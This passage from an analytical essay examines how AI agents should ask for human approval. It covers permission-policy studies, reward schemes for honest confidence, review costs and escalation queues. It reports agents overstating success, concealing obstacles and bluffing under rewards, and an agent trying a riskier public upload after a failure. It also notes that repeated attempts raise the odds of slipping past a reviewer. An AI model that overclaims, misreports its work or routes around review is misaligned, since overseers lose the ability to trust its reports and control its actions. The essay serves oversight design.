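
### What people choose when they write the rules first

Users might set better limits before the work begins, when they are not under pressure to finish. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this in August 2026 with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and the other seven were overreach, actions beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

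Each participant used one of three permission designs. One group of 34 approved or denied every action. A second group of 44 decided on only ten actions, including all seven overreach actions, because an AI model had already cleared eight harmless actions. The remaining 35 first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five necessary actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

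| | Approve every action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent on permissions | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Overreach prompts that people approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After statistical adjustment, people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than those with automated review, but that difference was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Writing rules led to fewer prompts than approving each action, but it didn't reliably reduce total time, including the time spent writing the rules. The assistant completed most of the necessary actions under all three designs, and participants felt about equally in control.

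The rules explain part of the result. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "ask" for all four categories. The rules sent 199 of the group's 245 overreach actions to a prompt, blocked 31 and let 15 run. Participants then approved 133 of the 199, so about 90% of the overreach that ran had explicit approval.

Why this group approved so much more of what it saw is less clear. The comparison of approval rates isn't quite fair, because people who had chosen "never" didn't see those prompts. But that can't explain the whole gap, because even counting every action that the rules blocked automatically, 60% of overreach ran in this group, compared with 40% when people approved each action. Participants may have treated a prompt they had requested as a formality, though Yan's data can't confirm this.

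Yan later recruited extra people for the rule-writing group alone, which weakens the random assignment. The gap was larger in the original random sample, at 25 points, but only 16 people in it had written rules. The money and messages were also imaginary. Some overreach was harmless or even welcome. For example, 88% of the group that approved every action let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would want. The study is therefore a better measure of whether people held the agent to the task than of whether they prevented harm.

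A system based on such rules also has to recognise which actions they cover. The experiment used fixed categories that Yan had checked, but Yan also built a working version in which a language model sorted tools by their descriptions. When Yan simulated a "never" rule for each type of action, the system missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending low-confidence cases to the user reduced the misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interventions to 7%.

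### Why "ask" postpones the choice

People can choose "Ask" in response to a penalty default without saying what they want. The 16 participants who chose it for every category may have had quite different views about spending and privacy, but their rules were identical, so they pooled as silent shippers do.

People have good reasons to choose "ask". Three of the four categories included both necessary actions and overreach, so "never" would have blocked useful actions and "allow" would have let unwanted ones through. Someone who will pay for a taxi but not a lounge pass can't express that in a single rule about spending. Before the day began, participants had judged two example actions in each category. They judged the two differently in 66 cases, 53 of which became "ask" rules.

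Mixed categories are only part of the explanation. In 22 cases, a participant wanted both examples allowed or both forbidden, but chose the matching rule in only 11 of them. Every private-information action in the experiment was overreach, so "never" would have blocked them all without hindering the task. Participants couldn't have known that, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask".

Postponing the decision gives the person more detail about the action, but they must then decide while the agent is waiting and the action already looks like part of the plan. Participants approved 24 of the 56 overreach actions that reached a prompt after they had said "never" to the same action beforehand. Some may have had good reasons to change their minds, but an advance rule would have protected any who didn't.

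Yan suggests showing people some of the actions that "ask" would send back to them, with an estimate of how often that would happen. After several similar approvals, the system could propose a narrower rule, such as allowing messages to one recipient while continuing to ask about new ones. A penalty default is supposed to bring out information. Asking once and recording the answer with its limits does this, but asking every time does not.

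### Where the contract analogy breaks

A shipper that withholds information can lose money by doing so, but an AI model has no money to lose, and the user bears the delay when software blocks the model's action. The model has a reason to avoid the block only if its training or its operator's instructions have given it one, and even then it may not disclose anything. A model trained to finish tasks could learn to describe its actions accurately, but it could also learn to give whatever description gets them approved, or to look for a route that no rule covers. In one incident inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode denied this and asked the user what to do. The obstacle was a technical failure, not a missing permission, but the agent still responded by trying something riskier instead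 of asking the user.

Designers therefore shouldn't rely on a penalty to make an agent disclose information. If the reviewer needs to know the amount and the payee, the software can read both from the payment request, whether or not the agent mentions them. A default can still put pressure on the operator, which, unlike the agent, has money at stake. An operator that promises its customers few interruptions may instruct its agent not to ask, and it will reconsider only if it bears the resulting losses.

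The contract models also assume that the parties know the default. Adler points out that a cap on liability brings out no information if every shipper believes the carrier is fully liable, because no shipper realises there is anything to declare. Users of agents often don't know what their agent may do without asking, which is another reason to make the developer responsible for speaking up, like the seller in Craswell's faulty-product example.

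Another difference is that a shipper declares its loss once per contract, whereas developers using Claude Code's manual prompts make dozens or hundreds of decisions a day, often within a single project. If each decision takes five seconds, 100 prompts take more than eight minutes, and one click on "always allow" ends them. In the carrier example, shippers with the most valuable cargo had the most to gain from opting out, so opting out was evidence of valuable cargo. With agents, the heaviest users gain the most from opting out, whatever their files are worth.

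Repeated attempts also make a harmful action more likely to get through. If a reviewer stops 90% of attempts and its errors are independent, an agent that tries five different ways has a 41% chance of getting one through. A limit of three attempts reduces that to 27%. The software has to count related attempts together, because a reviewer that judges each one separately can't detect the repetition.

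But a good answer is also more valuable when requests repeat. A permission that names the suppliers, the amount and an end date can replace dozens of prompts while still setting when the agent must ask again.

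## Rewarding honest reports of certainty and doubt

Scores can shape an AI model's behaviour somewhat as money shapes a shipper's. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Suppose an agent can avoid review by making a certainty claim, which is a statement or implied signal that an action is safe or authorised and needs no review. If a review lowers the agent's score, perhaps because the task takes longer or counts as unfinished, training favours the claim whether or not it is true. Developers have a similar incentive to avoid review when they judge a product by the share of tasks it completes without help.

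Most standard tests also reward guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine score each answer as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine is SWE-bench, which tests whether a model's repairs to software work. Under such grading, a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores better on average than admitting doubt. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give an example from SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost all of them and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer, but its accuracy is slightly lower than o4-mini's.

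### Why an agent might wrongly say it is sure

An honestly miscalibrated agent reports the estimate it has, but the estimate is wrong. There is plenty of evidence for this, including the inflated estimates that coding models gave of their own work. Such miscalibration can occur without any reward for sounding sure. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) asked the small model Qwen2.5-7B for answers and confidence before giving it any reinforcement learning. It was right 39.7% of the time, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.53.

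Some misleading reports from coding agents look like mistakes too. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that raised a service's default search limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see all the findings. The search page still requested 100 results at a time, so the new default had no effect there. The agent may have failed to check, but an agent that had learned to make its work sound finished could give the same false report. Overstated success accounts for 235 of the unfaithful claims in that study (69.3%).

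Agents can learn to overstate their certainty from graders who prefer confidence. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attached different confidence scores to identical responses and gave them to reward models, which stand in for human raters during training. The reward models consistently rated the high-confidence versions higher, even when the responses were the worse ones. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and hedged ones −1.86. Human raters also disliked hedging, although they didn't favour emphatic wording.

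Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, made models overclaim by changing the reward. They showed small models Python functions, half of which contained a planted bug. Answering "correct" always earned a fixed reward, even when the model was bluffing about a buggy function. Answering "buggy" with an input that exposed the bug earned a larger reward, but only if a program confirmed it. They predicted that honesty would survive if the average reward for trying to expose a bug was higher than the reward for bluffing. They tested this on code, logic puzzles and school mathematics, and honesty did not collapse in any run above that break-even point. In six of seven set-ups, it did collapse in runs far enough below that point, leaving at most 3% honest answers.

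Deliberate misstatement means claiming something despite having information that it is false. The evidence for it is thinner. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites tests in which researchers made tasks impossible by breaking tools or removing files, and agents concealed the obstacle and reported success. Those agents had already run into the obstacle, so a poor estimate of the odds is unlikely to explain their reports. Bottman and Oblomkov also examined their bluffing models' internal activity with a simple classifier fitted before the reinforcement learning. It still distinguished the two kinds of logic puzzle with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99, so the models had kept the information. However, the internal scores had shifted towards the false answer, so this does not prove that the models intended to deceive.

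The remedy for an agent's inaccurate confidence reports depends on the cause. If the agent is honestly miscalibrated, a company can correct for this using its own records. If the reward favours overclaiming, the developer can change it. Neither is enough if the agent deliberately misstates its confidence. That requires evidence that doesn't pass through the agent, or a reviewer that never reads the agent's justification.

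### When claiming certainty pays

Suppose that an unreviewed success earns the agent 1, asking earns *a*, and an unreviewed failure that someone detects costs *L*. If the agent's chance of success is *s*, claiming certainty earns *s* − (1 − *s*) × *L* on average. The agent does at least as well by claiming certainty as by asking when

*s* ≥ (*a* + *L*) / (1 + *L*).

With no penalty for failure, this threshold equals *a*, so an agent that earns 0.5 for asking will claim certainty whenever its chance of success is at least 50%.

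To place the switching point at a chosen level *t*, the designer sets

*L* = (*t* − *a*) / (1 − *t*).

If the agent should be 90% sure before it claims certainty, and asking earns 0.5, then *L* is 0.4 / 0.1 = 4.

This assumes that someone detects every failure. If only half come to light and the rest count as successes, an agent with a 90% chance of success earns 0.9 + 0.05 − 0.05 × *L* by claiming certainty. That equals 0.5 when *L* is 9, so the penalty has to more than double. If the designer leaves it at 4, the switching point slips to 80%. In general, when someone detects a share *d* of failures, the penalty has to be

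*L* = (1 − *a*) / (*d* × (1 − *t*)) − 1.

It rises to 49 if only one failure in ten comes to light, and no penalty is large enough if none do.

Different rewards can produce the same switching point. If every failure is detected, an agent should switch at 90% whether it earns nothing for asking and loses 9 for a failure, or earns 0.9 for asking and loses nothing for a failure. *TIAR* (2026) points out that a common training scheme, with 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, fixes the switching point at 50% for every task. That would be far too low for the payments agent, which should be 99.5% sure before it pays without review. If the payments agent earns 0.5 for asking, it should lose 99 for a failure.

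The next table keeps that penalty and changes the other settings. It assumes the agent knows the correct odds for each type of payment.

| Reward for asking | Failures detected | Agent claims certainty at | Payments it asks about | Total cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | All | 99.5% | New payees and unusual payments | $1,400 |
| 0.5 | One in ten | 95% | New payees | $3,650 |
| 0.95 | All | 99.95% | All | $5,000 |

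### Paying too much for doubt

The last row of the table shows how a large reward for asking produces over-escalation. A routine payment has a 99.9% chance of being fine, so once the reward for asking exceeds 0.9, the agent does better by asking about all 1,000 payments, however accurate its estimates are.

Bottman and Oblomkov saw something similar in their code experiments. When the average reward for exposing a bug was twice that for bluffing, the two models still judged 79% and 78% of correct programs to be correct after 100 rounds of training, about as many as before. When the average reward was three times as large, those shares fell to 45% and 52%. The models had become very good at flagging buggy programs, but they also flagged about half of the correct ones.

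A flat reward for expressing doubt also does little to make the doubts better founded. In some logic-puzzle runs, Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded honest answers at random, with the same average reward at the start as in runs where a program checked each answer. All nine random-reward runs below the break-even point collapsed, while five of the nine matching checked runs survived because their models got better at producing valid evidence. This suggests giving an agent more credit for a question that identifies a real problem than for one that merely interrupts someone.

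Even a well-chosen reward may not produce the behaviour the formula predicts. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) trained separate models with different rewards for abstaining. A right answer always earned 1 and a wrong answer −1. When abstaining earned −1, the models answered nearly everything. At −0.9, a model should abstain only if its chance of being right is below 5%, but the share of questions answered fell abruptly. Raising the reward further, up to 0, made little difference.

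*KARL* (2026) offers an explanation for such collapses. The training compares several attempts at the same question. Early on, the comparisons that teach a model about abstaining mostly contain wrong answers and abstentions but no right answers, so abstaining scores best. The model then stops trying to answer before it has discovered what it can do. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), moderate rewards were more successful, reducing wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

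The order of training matters too. On their harder puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov trained three runs with a reward slightly below the break-even point, and these ended with 20% to 47% honest answers. Three other runs started from a model that had first been rewarded only for valid evidence, and these ended with 78% to 82% honest answers under the same final reward.

### Scoring the stated confidence

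A developer can also ask the agent to state its confidence as a number and score that. A scoring rule is proper if the agent does best, on average, by stating its true estimate. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, where success counts as 1, failure counts as 0, and lower scores are better. If the agent thinks a payment to a new payee has a 70% chance of being fine, it gets the best score on average by stating 70%.

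| Stated confidence | Penalty if the payment is fine | Penalty if it is harmful | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

The honest report has the lowest average penalty because the gap is squared. If the penalty were the plain gap, the average penalty would be 0.42 for an honest report of 70% and 0.30 for a report of 100%, so the agent would do better by exaggerating.

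Damani and colleagues give a model 1 point for a correct answer and subtract the Brier score. A model that honestly reports its chance *s* of being right earns *s*² on average, so it gains by finding better answers as well as by reporting its confidence accurately. They warn against using the logarithmic score, another proper rule, instead because its penalties have no upper limit. With that rule, an honest answer with an even chance of being right earns −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero earns 0.

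Scoring an agent's stated confidence is closely related to rewarding its claims and questions. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) averaged the reward for answering or abstaining at a single confidence threshold over all possible thresholds, which gave a version of the Brier score. The averaged reward gives the agent a reason to reveal its confidence, rather than only whether it is above or below one threshold, so a company can change its threshold without retraining the agent.

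But a small benefit from avoiding review can outweigh the Brier penalty. Suppose an unusual payment has a 97% chance of being fine. If the agent states 99.5% to avoid review, its average penalty rises by only 0.025², or about 0.0006. Any bonus larger than that for finishing without review makes the exaggeration worthwhile. The developer therefore has to score the estimate separately and make sure the agent gets the same reward whether or not its estimate triggers a review.

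### Results from training and testing

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. The table compares ordinary training, which rewarded only correct answers, with training that also used the Brier score.

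| | Before training | Correctness only | Correctness and Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, same kind of question | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| ECE, same kind of question | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| ECE, six other tests | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

Training with the Brier score nearly eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions, with almost no loss of accuracy. Ordinary training made calibration worse on the other tests, which is further evidence that rewards can teach overconfidence. The new method halved the original error on those tests to 0.21, but that is still far too high for an agent that has to distinguish 97% from 99.9%. The experiment also relied on questions with known answers, so a company that wants to train a payments agent this way needs to find out which of its unreviewed payments were harmful. *RL-ARC* (2026) combines accuracy and the Brier score in the same way,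 and also uses the confidence a model expresses while reasoning.

Changing how tests are scored could give developers a reason to use such methods. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues proposed adding a confidence target to each question in existing benchmarks. For example, a model could be told to answer only if it is more than 75% sure, because a mistake loses 3 points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0.

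Their 2026 article tests the idea with a simple safeguard: a model answers twice and abstains if the answers are inconsistent. On SimpleQA with ordinary grading, the safeguard lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer aiming for accuracy would leave it out. When the question stated a 1-point penalty for errors, the safeguard raised the score from 0.46 to 0.55. It also helped GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 when the question stated the scoring.

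Stating the penalty didn't make the models well calibrated. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites a test in which an older model, GPT-4o, made the opposite mistake, abstaining on 47% of questions when the stated threshold was only 10%. It also cites an experiment in which a model trained to adjust to different penalties responded only weakly to them. That is another reason to have ordinary software apply the threshold.

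### Banks that cry wolf

Raising the penalty for not reporting doubts, in order to curb overconfidence, can flood the reviewer with reports. Banks have to report suspicious transactions to the authorities, who use the reports to decide what to investigate. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) models what happens when the government fines a bank for failing to report money laundering but never for reporting an innocent customer.

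Suppose that one transaction in ten is money laundering and that the bank's warning signs are right 90% of the time. Half of the transactions that look suspicious are then money laundering, compared with about 1.2% of those that look innocent. Filing a report costs the bank $100, and the authorities discover 20% of the laundering that it doesn't report. Leaving aside the cost of monitoring, the bank reports suspicious-looking transactions once the fine for unreported laundering exceeds $1,000, and innocent-looking ones too once it exceeds $41,000. At that point, the chance that a reported transaction is money laundering falls from 50% to 10%, the same as for any transaction, so the authorities are no better informed than if the bank had reported nothing.

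Takáts found US data consistent with this. Fines by the US Treasury's financial-crime agency for failing to file reports rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. The agency complained of "defensive filing", banks reporting transactions regardless of how suspicious they are. These are national trends, so other changes in law enforcement could also explain the fall in prosecutions.

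Evidence from Italy is more encouraging. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, compared banks' reports before and after on-site inspections. Inspections led to more reports, and the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. Pressure on banks can therefore produce useful information. An inspector can examine how a bank decides what to report, whereas a fine for a missed case gives the bank no reason to be selective.

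Takáts mainly proposes lowering the fines, while keeping them high enough to make banks monitor transactions. He also suggests a fee for each report and a safe harbour, under which banks that report well would face no fines for some period. Less intuitively, he argues that fines should fall as money laundering becomes more harmful. The authorities will then investigate more, and a smaller fine is enough to deter a bank that is more likely to be caught. Likewise, the agent's penalty *L* can be smaller when the company detects more failures.

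### A price on requests

For an agent, a fee can be a deduction from its training score. The payments agent in the earlier example asked about everything because asking earned 0.95. Deducting 0.45 for each request restores the reward for asking to 0.5 and the switching point to 99.5%.

Once the agent is in use, the company can charge the team that runs it for each review, but it then needs to charge for failures too. Suppose the payments team pays $5 per review, the cost of the reviewer's time, and also bears the $1,000 loss from each harmful payment. Its cheapest choice is then to request the 100 reviews a day that are best for the company. If the team paid only for reviews, it would request none, and if it bore only the losses, it would request reviews of all 1,000 payments.

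The fee doesn't have to shrink the team's budget. Takáts suggests returning the money to the banking industry as a whole, since the fee is meant to discourage unnecessary reports. The company could likewise give the team a fixed $500 a day for reviews and let it keep what it doesn't spend. A safe harbour could cover failures where the log shows the agent checked the right records and its estimate fitted the evidence.

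Unlike the banks in this model, which can only report a transaction or stay silent, an agent can attach a probability to every request. If the probabilities are honest, a reviewer who receives 1,000 requests can start with the riskiest. Excess requests still waste the reviewer's time, but they don't hide the riskiest ones. Proper scoring rules thus keep the probabilities informative, while fees limit the number of requests.

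### Asking in order to shift the blame

A company may also want its agent to ask for approval because approval moves responsibility to someone else. *The Illusion of Control*, an article from the American Council on Science and Health, describes a study in which people judged a fatal or ruinous failure by an autonomous system. After a car crash, they condemned the human more when the car had a manual mode. They still held the manufacturer more liable than the human, but less so than when there was no manual mode. The researchers ran similar surveys about robotic surgery, X-ray interpretation and financial decisions.

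Suppose a harmful payment costs the agent's developer $1,000 in compensation if the agent acted alone, but only $200 if a person approved it. Adding an approval prompt to every routine payment saves the developer an average of $0.80 per payment, even if the reviewer never catches anything. But the customer pays $5 for each review, which could prevent at most $1 of expected harm, so the prompt raises the total cost even though the developer saves money.

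A deployer can do the same to its own staff. If it sends all 1,000 payments to one clerk, who spends 30 seconds on each, the work takes more than eight hours a day. The log will contain a named person's approval for every payment, although nobody could investigate a doubtful invoice in 30 seconds. JOLT Digest, a Harvard law and technology publication, discusses human overseers as a "liability sponge" for this reason. It points out that the law can't make people intervene when a system fails if long periods of passive supervision have left them unable to react.

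The surveys show that companies have a motive, but not how often they act on it. A customer can weaken the motive with a contract that says an approval reduces the developer's liability only if the reviewer had the information, time and authority to refuse. The customer can also make the developer pay for reviews that its own settings require. If the developer pays $5 per review, a prompt that saves it $0.80 is no longer worth adding.

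## Counting what requests cost in labour and delay

In the payments example, a review costs $5. That covers a few minutes of a clerk's time, but a request can also break the clerk's concentration, leave the agent idle and hold up other requests. *LHAW* (2026), which tests agents on long tasks with missing instructions, groups the drawbacks of asking a question into interruption, delay and lost trust. To set a threshold, a company needs costs it can measure.

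| Cost of a request | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Interruption | Time the person needs to get back to their earlier work at full speed |
| Reading and deciding | Time from opening the request to answering it |
| Idle agent | Time the task stands still, multiplied by what an hour's delay costs |
| Repeated work | Steps that the agent discards or does again after the answer |
| Delay to other requests | Extra time the rest of the queue waits because of this request |

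Interrupting a reviewer can cost more than the time spent answering. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research in which software developers took 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an interruption while fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes during work on architecture or security. Suppose the clerk's time costs $75 an hour, so $5 covers four minutes. If each request also breaks the clerk's concentration for ten minutes, its full cost is $17.50 and the threshold rises from 0.5% to 1.75%. Unusual payments, at 3%, are still worth reviewing. If the clerk loses half an hour, the request costs $42.50, the threshold rises to 4.25%, and those payments are no longer worth reviewing. Answering ten requests in one sitting spreads a ten-minute interruption over all of them and lowers the cost to $6.25 each. The payments have to wait for the sitting, but that rarely matters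 for an invoice due next week.

Halving the number of requests may save less than half the reading time. In Yan's experiment, people spent about eight seconds on each prompt when they approved every action, but about twelve when a model had already cleared the harmless ones, probably because the remaining prompts needed more thought.

An idle agent costs little, so a delay matters mainly when someone is waiting for the result. The agent could switch to another task, but switching can make it less effective. In *Switch-SWE* (2026), seven coding agents left a task unfinished, worked on others from the same project and then came back to it. Their completion rates were 6 to 15 percentage points lower than when they worked without switching, and they cost more to run. Good notes make it easier to resume a task. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, interrupted coding agents and had others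 take over. Successors with the first agent's log or notes needed 20% to 59% fewer steps than those that had only the unfinished code, although the notes had less effect on whether they solved the task.

The delay to other requests depends on how busy the reviewer already is. In the payments example, 100 daily reviews at four minutes each fill 83% of an eight-hour day. In the simplest queue model, with random arrivals and random review times, the average wait is the average review time multiplied by the ratio of the reviewer's busy time to free time.

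| Requests per day | Share of the day the clerk is busy | Average wait before a review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 42% | 3 minutes |
| 100 | 83% | 20 minutes |
| 110 | 92% | 44 minutes |
| 120 | 100% | Keeps growing |

Going from 100 to 110 requests adds 24 minutes to the wait for each of the original 100. Each extra request takes four minutes of labour and adds an average of four hours to the combined wait for the original 100.

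### Agents that share one person

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* models a queue in which the agents may be able to find the answers themselves. Each agent lacks one fact, such as the longest delivery time a purchasing manager will accept. In each period, it can search records, do parts of the task that don't depend on the missing fact, or wait. It can continue searching or working after it submits a question, and it withdraws the question if a search succeeds. The manager is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. The model includes penalties for delay, each search, notifying the manager and the manager's answer.

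Suppose that two agents each need an answer that only the manager has. An hour's delay costs $4 on one task and $1 on the other. The manager has an even chance of being free in any hour, so each answer takes two hours on average. Leaving aside the other costs, the delay costs

- $10 if each agent has its own manager (2 × $4 + 2 × $1);
- $12 if they share one who answers the $4 task first (2 × $4 + 4 × $1);
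- $18 if they share one who answers the $1 task first (2 × $1 + 4 × $4).

Sharing the manager therefore costs at least $2, because the less urgent task waits two extra hours.

Searching can spare the manager a question, but each failed search is evidence that the records don't contain the answer. Suppose there is a 60% chance that they do, and that each search finds the answer half the time if it is there. The first search has a 30% chance of success. If each search fails, the chance of success on the next falls to 21%, 14%, 8%, 4% and then 2%. If finding the answer saves $3 in delay and the manager's time, and a search costs $0.10, searching is worthwhile only while the chance of success is above 3.3%. The agent should therefore stop searching after five failures.

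An agent with other work to do on the same task may do better to ask early. In one of the paper's cases, an hour's delay, a notification and an answer each count as 1 unit, a search counts as 0.1, and the manager is free half the time. The records have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and one search shows whether they do.

| | Expected cost if the agent searches first | Expected cost if it asks first |
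|---|---|---|
| No other work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One hour of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 |

If the agent asks first and the manager is free, the agent can do its other work during the hour in which the manager answers, whereas a search would have used up that hour. Asking first raises the chance that the manager will have to answer, from 50% to 75%, yet the total cost falls. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it uses people's time.

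The manager also has to choose which question to answer first. The paper proves that no score based only on a question's own urgency and its chance of being settled by a search is always optimal. In its example, restated in dollars, the manager is always free and answers one question an hour. An hour's delay costs $400 for task A and $100 for task B, and a search has a 75% chance of settling A and a 10% chance of settling B. Answering A first costs $610 on average, compared with $613.50 for answering B first.

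Adding task C changes the best order for A and B, even though those two tasks stay the same. An hour's delay on C costs $50, and only the manager knows the answer. Answering A first now costs $765, while answering B first costs $736. Starting with A costs more because the search for B will probably fail, leaving both B and C in the queue. If the manager starts with B, the search for A will probably succeed and leave only C.

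Finding the best policy exactly takes too long when there are many tasks, so the researchers approximate it. They solve each task alone and each pair of tasks together, then add up the costs of sharing, such as the $2 in the two-agent example. Across 864 simulated groups of three or four tasks, the approximation's average cost was within 0.07% of the optimum. It was 18% lower than always asking about the most urgent task, 29% lower than searching once and then asking, and 31% lower than asking in random order.

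Most of that saving came from weighing whether to search or ask, which each agent can do alone. In these small groups, a version that ignored the other agents cost only about 1% more. Coordination saved more in larger groups, reaching 12% with 48 tasks. In a test with real language models, coordination made no difference when the manager was always available and searches were expensive, because the best choice was to ask every question.

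The model assumes that every answer is correct, that agents never act on a guess, and that the manager's availability in one period doesn't affect their availability in the next. Real managers tend to answer several questions at once, which makes it more useful to have the questions ready when they do.

### When a person has to take over the work

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied handovers from an AI agent to human workers in customer service at Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform. In August 2024, Alibaba randomly divided 647 workers into two groups. One group handled all its chats without the agent. In the other, the agent handled standardised requests while the workers supervised it and handled everything else. Monitoring software passed a chat to the worker when a request was beyond the agent's abilities or the customer seemed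 frustrated, and workers could also step in on their own initiative.

The agent handled 11,069 chats, and people took over 65% of them. The table compares these chats with similar ones that people handled from start to finish. It converts the changes in length from the logarithms that Wang and colleagues report.

| What led to the handover | Share of the agent's chats | Length of chat | Customer rating (1 to 5) | Customers who came back with the same issue |
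|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software found a technical problem | 44% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software found an upset customer | 9% | +50% | −0.93 | +6 points |
| Worker stepped in | 12% | +10% | −0.52 | −3 points (weak evidence) |
| No handover | 35% | −48% | −0.86 | No clear change |

Workers could repair the agent's technical failures, although this made the chat longer. They did much worse once the customer was upset. After taking over from an agent that had upset a customer, they sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with 10.0 after a technical problem. They also asked for less information and offered fewer solutions, although they showed as much empathy. Wang and colleagues suggest that these handovers came so late that workers saw little hope of saving the chat.

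Differences between customers may explain part of the gap. Alibaba assigned workers at random, but not the types of handover. The researchers matched the chats on twelve characteristics, but did not choose comparison chats in which the customer had become upset. Some upset customers might have given a human worker a low rating too. Earlier handovers still look promising, since chats went better when workers stepped in on their own initiative, but the experiment did not vary the timing.

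The length of a handed-over chat also overstates the worker's labour, because the agent handled the beginning. To measure how much labour a handover takes, a company should time the worker separately and count the effect on the worker's other tasks. At Taobao, that effect was positive. Workers with the agent switched away less often from the chats they handled themselves, which became about 2% shorter and received ratings 0.09 points higher. Across all chats, length fell by about 3%, with no clear change in ratings or repeat contacts.

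### When nobody answers

A request can also go unanswered. Amazon Web Services' guidance *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends a time limit, after which the request goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back on a safe default. It also recommends monitoring the length of the queue.

The safe default depends on the harm inaction would cause. For example, an agent still waiting for a reviewer's reply might miss a 5 p.m. deadline and incur $50 in late fees on a legitimate payment.

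| | Expected cost of paying | Expected cost of holding the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual payment | $30 | $48.50 |
| Payment to a new payee | $300 | $35 |

On these figures, the agent should make the unusual payment and hold the one to a new payee. But if the agent pays whenever the reviewer doesn't reply in time, a fraudster has a reason to submit an invoice just before the deadline, or to flood the reviewer with other invoices. The company should therefore allow payment without a reply only for small payments that the agent clearly has permission to make. If the agent was asking for permission, it should treat the lack of a reply as a refusal.

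Stopping to wait can itself be dangerous. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog. From about 5 p.m., some cars waited at junctions for an answer and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

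In a filing to California's transport regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Ordinary traffic caused some of these stops. A Waymo representative acknowledged that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo's *Advice not control* reports that the company had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026.

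Waiting a few seconds at a dark junction is cautious, but waiting several minutes in a traffic lane can block an ambulance. An agent that may have to wait should therefore ask before it reaches a point where stopping does harm. The payments agent should ask before making the first of two payments that have to go out together.

The power cut also led many cars to send the same request at once, so staffing for an average day could not have kept the queue short. A bank outage could cause the same problem for the payments agent by making hundreds of routine payments look unusual. In such cases, one answer should settle many requests. Waymo can now mark a whole area as having a blackout, which gives the cars the context they need, so they send fewer requests. It has also added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights.

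### Asking before, during or after the work

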